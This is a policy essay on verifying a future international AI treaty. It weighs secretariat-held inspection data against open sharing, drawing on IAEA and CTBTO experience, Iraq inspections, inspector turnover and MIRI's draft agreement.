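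The simpler parts of these tools are easier to share. In the warhead protocol, inspectors can take spare detectors home, where a university physics department could test them. Every state in the treaty could also take part in selecting random samples. If each state submitted a secret number in advance and all the numbers were combined to choose the samples, a state that had rolled dice for its own number would know that nobody could have predicted the choice.

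It would still have to take the verdict on those samples from others. If American and Chinese machines gave the same verdict on a third country, that verdict would be open to the same doubt as a joint finding by American and Chinese inspectors. Similarly, Marleau and colleagues point out that the simplest zero-knowledge proofs convince only the person who set the puzzles, because anyone else could suspect the two sides of staging the exchange.

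## Can inspection data stay with an international secretariat?

A treaty could also leave the evidence with a secretariat, the permanent international staff that runs inspections for the members. The secretariat's analysts would study the inspectors' logs and measurements and give governments only a conclusion, such as that no training run in a certain country had exceeded the limit. Only the analysts would need to understand AI training. If governments were content with only a conclusion, *m*, the number of states that must be able to judge the findings, would fall almost to zero and the dilemma would disappear.

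The IAEA already works roughly like this. When it finds no sign that a state has diverted or hidden nuclear material, it draws a "broader conclusion" that all the material there remained in peaceful use. Kelley points out that Iraq had received this conclusion by 2012, but some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds were found in Mosul two years later. A few kilograms may matter little, but governments that had seen only the conclusion could not look for what the IAEA had missed.

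### The test-ban organisation shares everything

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) does the opposite. The treaty, adopted in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. But its network of more than 300 monitoring stations already records vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

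The CTBTO emphasises in *International Data Centre* that the data "belong to the Member States". Every state that has signed the treaty has a right to all of the data, raw and analysed. Computers send out lists of possible events one, four and six hours after they happen, and analysts issue a corrected list within two days. The centre supplies the evidence, and each government decides whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

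Many governments could not do this without help, so CTBTO trains and equips national data centres. According to its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), the organisation has trained more than 12,700 technical staff and station operators since 1999. About 2,000 authorised users in 153 states can now obtain the data, while 34 signatories have no access yet. Since 2022, CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* has installed equipment in poorer and smaller countries and taught people to use it. Recent participants came from Bolivia, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Yemen, among others. CTBTO's *Training Course on NDC Capacity Building* describes a nearly three-week course in Vienna in March 2026 that included practice in analysing real data.

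This is the closest existing model for teaching almost every country to verify a treaty, and it seems to carry very little risk. The skills are mostly those of a seismologist. Jamaica's national data centre, for example, is a university's earthquake unit. Libya sent people to a 2024 course on radioactive particles, 20 years after giving up its bomb programme. But someone who can recognise fallout is hardly any closer to building a bomb.

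### Why an enrichment plant cannot do the same

The test-ban network's instruments record signals that have already left the test site. A large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so the state that set it off cannot keep the vibrations private. Analysts can use them to work out where and when the explosion happened and roughly how big it was, but not how to build the bomb.

The cascade floor of an enrichment plant is the most useful place for inspectors to take measurements, but it also reveals the most about the technology. If the IAEA sent photographs of that floor to every member state, it would be distributing centrifuge technology. Raw data are therefore safe to share when inspectors can use them to answer their question and the data don't reveal how the technology works.

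AI inspections would produce both kinds of data. Outsiders can often obtain satellite pictures, chip sales data and figures for the electricity a data centre draws from the grid, just as they can record vibrations in the ground. Training code, job logs and second-by-second power readings are more like photographs of the cascade floor. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026) proposes a monitoring network for AI modelled partly on the test-ban network. It would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns in the use of cloud services, along with whatever information developers volunteered. Inspectors would visit mainly when something looked odd, but they could also visit the largest sites routinely.

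Most of this could go to all members, but perhaps not the cloud data, which would reveal a lot about companies' customers. The harder problem is that outside measurements, including power readings, often cannot settle the question. The test-ban network has a similar weakness, since vibrations alone cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, and radioactive traces can take weeks to reach a station or may never arrive. The test-ban treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve such doubts, but only once it enters into force. An AI treaty would need inspections from the start, so its members would have to decide who may see the sensitive data those inspections produce.

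### Have secrets stayed inside?

A secretariat protects developers' methods only if its people keep them secret. IAEA staff have no security clearances, and Kelley writes that the UN had few ways of vetting the people it hired for Iraq. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former military head of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Officials from UNSCOM, the UN commission that ran the wider search for Iraq's banned weapons, brought a contract interpreter to question him. Kamel told them to send the interpreter out of the room because the man worked for him.

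Inspectors also deliberately revealed secrets to speed up their work. The United States had drawn maps of Iraqi sites from classified satellite pictures and had forbidden inspectors to show them to Iraqi officials. Inspectors broke the rule almost immediately. The Iraqis then adopted the American numbers for the buildings and refused to say which of their own numbers matched, so the inspectors worked hard to reconcile the two systems, often without success. Some UNSCOM inspectors also showed the Iraqis secret aerial photographs.

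Information also flowed from Iraq to foreign governments. In Bahrain, Western intelligence officers briefed inspectors on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. The IAEA's Iraq team sent its daily reports and photographs to UNSCOM in New York, and the five permanent members of the Security Council routinely received them. Kelley adds that UNSCOM let some of its missile inspectors use their visits to plant sensing devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. In his view this damaged UNSCOM beyond repair, and the UN later replaced it.

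Kelley belonged to the IAEA team, which he compares favourably with UNSCOM, so he is not a neutral witness to this last episode. Iraq was also a defeated country under unusually harsh inspections, and he does not say that any of these people leaked a bomb design. But an AI developer would have good reason to fear the same behaviour. A device hidden in a server room could collect far more than an inspector could remember, and the governments best able to plant one already have companies that could use what it collected.

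Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk of leaks, but less than one might expect. Suppose each person who sees a developer's code has a 1 in 200 chance of leaking it each year. With ten such people, the chance of at least one leak over seven years is 1 − 0.995^70, or about 30 per cent. With 40 people, it is about 75 per cent. The 1 in 200 figure is invented, and real leaks would not be independent, but a secretariat large enough to inspect the world's data centres should probably plan for some leaks.

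Records kept only inside the secretariat are also easier to lose. The IAEA kept its inspection reports and photographs from South Africa in Vienna and did not share them with member states. In the late 1990s it lost the files on the inspectors' day-to-day work. Some turned up in 2008, but somebody then shredded them. The inspectors have all retired and many have died, so what they learned about checking a dismantled weapons programme is largely lost. The Iraq records survived better, partly because the distribution that gave five governments an intelligence benefit also left copies outside Vienna.

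An AI secretariat would need its old records even more, because a new way of disguising training might become recognisable only years after a developer had used it. Kelley describes a procedure that could help. When a French-led team copied the computer drives of Iraqi trading companies in 2003, it made two identical copies of each and left one with the Iraqi authorities under an IAEA seal. It also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit, so either side could prove tampering by the other. After the invasion, an American search team found the sealed drives in Baghdad and asked the IAEA what they were. The IAEA asked for them back but never got them. A treaty could reduce the risk of losing records this way by storing encrypted copies in several countries and dividing the key among them.

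### Where inspectors go afterwards

Staff take what they know with them when they leave, even if they never copy a file. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source, but the figures fit Epoch AI's estimate of about $350,000 for junior researchers. An engineer could therefore earn nearly four times as much, and possibly far more, by leaving the inspectorate. The OPCW, which inspects for the chemical weapons treaty, also limits employment to seven years, so most people cannot spend a whole career there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this rule already causes a brain drain.

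Term limits spread inspection skills beyond the secretariat, because more trained staff leave. With 300 technical posts and seven-year terms, about 43 people leave each year, which makes 900 former inspectors after 21 years. If people stayed for 25 years, only 12 would leave each year, or about 250 over the same period, and many of them would be retiring. But AI methods change quickly, so permanent staff would fall behind. Somebody who last worked on a training run 15 years ago would not be much use at spotting a disguised one, and the secretariat would have to keep asking developers to teach its staff the latest methods.

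The damage also depends on who hires the inspectors when they leave. Premise 3 of the dilemma, that expertise in judging the findings raises a state's own ability to train frontier models, is most worrying if inspectors go home to countries with no frontier developer. But the pay gap would draw the best of them to the leading companies, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. Those companies might learn each other's secrets, which is bad for the developers that were inspected, but no new country would gain the ability to train a frontier model. A treaty that halted frontier training would give companies less reason to hire, so more inspectors would go home. The methods they had seen would also stay valuable for longer.

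Money could solve part of the problem if only a few people saw the methods. Paying 40 specialists $1 million a year each would cost $40 million, less than a third of the test-ban organisation's 2025 budget of $139 million. Paying all 300 inspectors that much would cost more than twice that budget. The secretariat could also pay specialists to stay out of the industry for a year after they left. While development continues, rivals often rediscover a secret method within months, so a year's delay would remove much of the method's value. The delay would not address the specialists' general skill, which stays useful for longer.

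The test-ban organisation, CTBTO, has chosen a different arrangement for the on-site inspections it hopes to conduct one day. It keeps a roster of about 240 trained people, including its own staff and experts nominated by governments. The nominated experts return to their ordinary jobs between exercises. This arrangement is cheap, and it gives governments people of their own who understand the inspections. For AI code review, it would be the quickest way to spread developers' methods.

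### Would governments accept a conclusion without the data?

Under Premise 1 of the dilemma, inspection data cannot stay with a secretariat, because states trust findings about a training run only if many of them can judge those findings for themselves. Governments have sensible reasons to want this. They may impose sanctions, restart their own training or even go to war because of a finding, and they bear the consequences if it is wrong. They also know that powerful members put pressure on secretariats. Kelley writes that as late as 2003 the United States constantly pressed the Iraq team to say in public that there were "unsettled issues", so that inspections would go on indefinitely.

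The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes shows how little a correct finding may achieve. Inspectors matched the tubes, which were supposedly for centrifuges, to an Italian rocket and found that they were much cheaper than Washington had claimed. They then spent several days searching trading companies with forensic specialists from France and the American national laboratories. They also resolved other suspicious purchases, including ring magnets that turned out to be for loudspeakers, and found no deal related to nuclear weapons. In early March 2003 they had to leave Iraq because war was about to begin.

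Kelley helped to lead the Iraq team and is defending its work, but the American search after the invasion confirmed its findings. A government can reject a sound finding even when it has the expertise to recognise it. The United States had its own centrifuge experts and plenty of access to the evidence, so a shortage of people able to judge the findings cannot explain why it acted against them.

Governments without such experts had to choose between trusting Washington and trusting the inspectors. Some of the evidence would have been easy for them to check. A procurement officer can compare prices, or check the measurements in a tender against those of a known rocket, without learning anything about centrifuges. A secretariat that released documents like these with its conclusion would give many governments reason to trust it, at almost no risk.

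Sharing all the data does not guarantee agreement either. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that the available data from the test-ban network and other civilian seismic networks were inconclusive. This is awkward for the association, which campaigns for the treaty, because it means the network could not settle the matter. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to the accusations against China and Russia.

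Open data did improve the debate, though, because any member with a national data centre could see without relying on a secretariat that the shared evidence neither proved nor disproved the charge. The system works better for large explosions. Twenty-two stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006 and located it to within an area of 880 square kilometres, while 189 stations detected the much larger one in 2017 and narrowed the area to 109 square kilometres. But North Korea announced its tests, so governments had little to dispute.

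The design of past treaties also suggests what governments will accept. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from an international institution carried out the verification in 47.4 per cent of the multilateral cases but only 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones. If each mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, these percentages can only correspond to 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones.

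In nearly all the bilateral cases, the two sides inspected each other. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty between the United States and China alone would probably follow this pattern and would not need a secretariat. Mutual inspection becomes unmanageable as more states join. Two states need only two teams, but 50 states would need 2,450 if each sent one to every other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

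The figures are a reason to expect a secretariat in a global AI treaty, but they give little indication of whether members would let it keep the data to itself. The test-ban organisation is also an international institution, and it shares all its data with its members. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms also had no institutional inspectors.

Premise 1 is probably too strong. Governments often accept IAEA conclusions without seeing the files, and 34 signatories of the test-ban treaty have no access to data they are entitled to, although some may lack equipment rather than interest. A more plausible version is that most governments would accept a conclusion if a few states they trusted, not all of them great powers, had examined the evidence.

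### Sharing part of the evidence

Australia could supply some of those trusted examiners, according to the Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust*. It argues that countries without frontier developers make better verifiers because they have no companies to favour and no frontier programme that a rival's secrets could improve. Australia gained technical skill and political standing by hosting 21 test-ban monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. The article recommends that the government fund a similar research programme on AI verification and test the methods in Australian data centres.

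Under Premise 3, a country without a frontier developer has the most to gain from what its inspectors learn, whereas the Lowy Institute treats the lack of a developer as a reason for trust. Both can be right, since a country with few chips could do little with the knowledge, while one with many chips but few skilled engineers could gain a lot. Australia already hosts 160 data centres and has 90 more in development, so it may not stay in the safer group. The Lowy Institute also acknowledges that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

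Regional teams would give many governments an expert they trust with fewer specialists. If each of the 187 signatories of the test-ban treaty trained three specialists in AI code review, there would be 561, while eight regional teams of six would need only 48. But neighbours are often rivals, and each specialist would still have a home country and a future employer. A team whose members all came from the region's richest state would not reassure the other states much.

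Another option is for each government to send a vetted liaison officer to the secretariat. The officer would read the evidence on the premises, take no copies, and report home only whether the conclusion seemed sound. The history of the Iraq team suggests some caution, because from 1992 to 2004 its American deputy leader was always on loan from a national laboratory and the US intelligence community. Kelley was one of these deputies. Liaison officers would presumably have similar loyalties, and they could remember what they read even without copies. Reserving the most sensitive files for officers from states that already train frontier models would be safer, but it would leave the other states dependent on those states again.

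These arrangements could work together if the secretariat released its evidence in tiers.

| Evidence | Who would see it | What they could judge | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, hourly power use, total FLOP | All members | Whether the declared figures add up | The scale of a developer's work |
| Sampled job logs, detailed power readings | Regional teams and liaison officers | Whether the sampling was fair and the logs are plausible | Utilisation, failures, perhaps the batch size |
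| Training code and data | A few specialists, on the premises | Whether the run followed the rules | The training methods |

Under a simple FLOP limit, the data open to all members would let every government repeat much of the calculation, as national data centres do with the test-ban data. Under a rule about training methods, the decisive evidence would be in the most restricted tier, and most governments would have to trust the specialists. The secretariat could also release files after a delay. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a two-year-old method needs about nine times as much compute as the latest one, so publishing it would do less harm. A delay would not work under a halt, because a halt is supposed to stop methods from improving.

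MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict AI research as well as training. The technical body that runs the agreement would have to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Those two countries could invite other members to their discussions and show them relevant secrets, but would not have to. Both countries would have to approve any inspection of a suspected site. The inspectors would have to be acceptable to the country being inspected and the country that requested the inspection, and could pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

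The draft gives developers some protection. For training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which it allows with approval, developers must open all their code and data to the technical body's staff. These inspectors would work under supervision, the system would record what they looked at, and they could not take any data away. But the body could also ask for copies of the model, which it would apparently have to pass on to Washington and Beijing under the rule against filtering. If a French company trained a medical model, both governments could end up with its weights. The company's methods would be less exposed, because runs of this size could use only techniques from an approved list.

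These terms keep uplift low, since the two countries that see everything already know how to train frontier models. But they do little to earn the trust of other members, who would depend on two powers with a shared interest in staying ahead. An amendment could let the remaining members elect two or three states to receive the same unfiltered information. China would object to Australia, and the United States would object to a close partner of China, so the seats might have to be filled in pairs.
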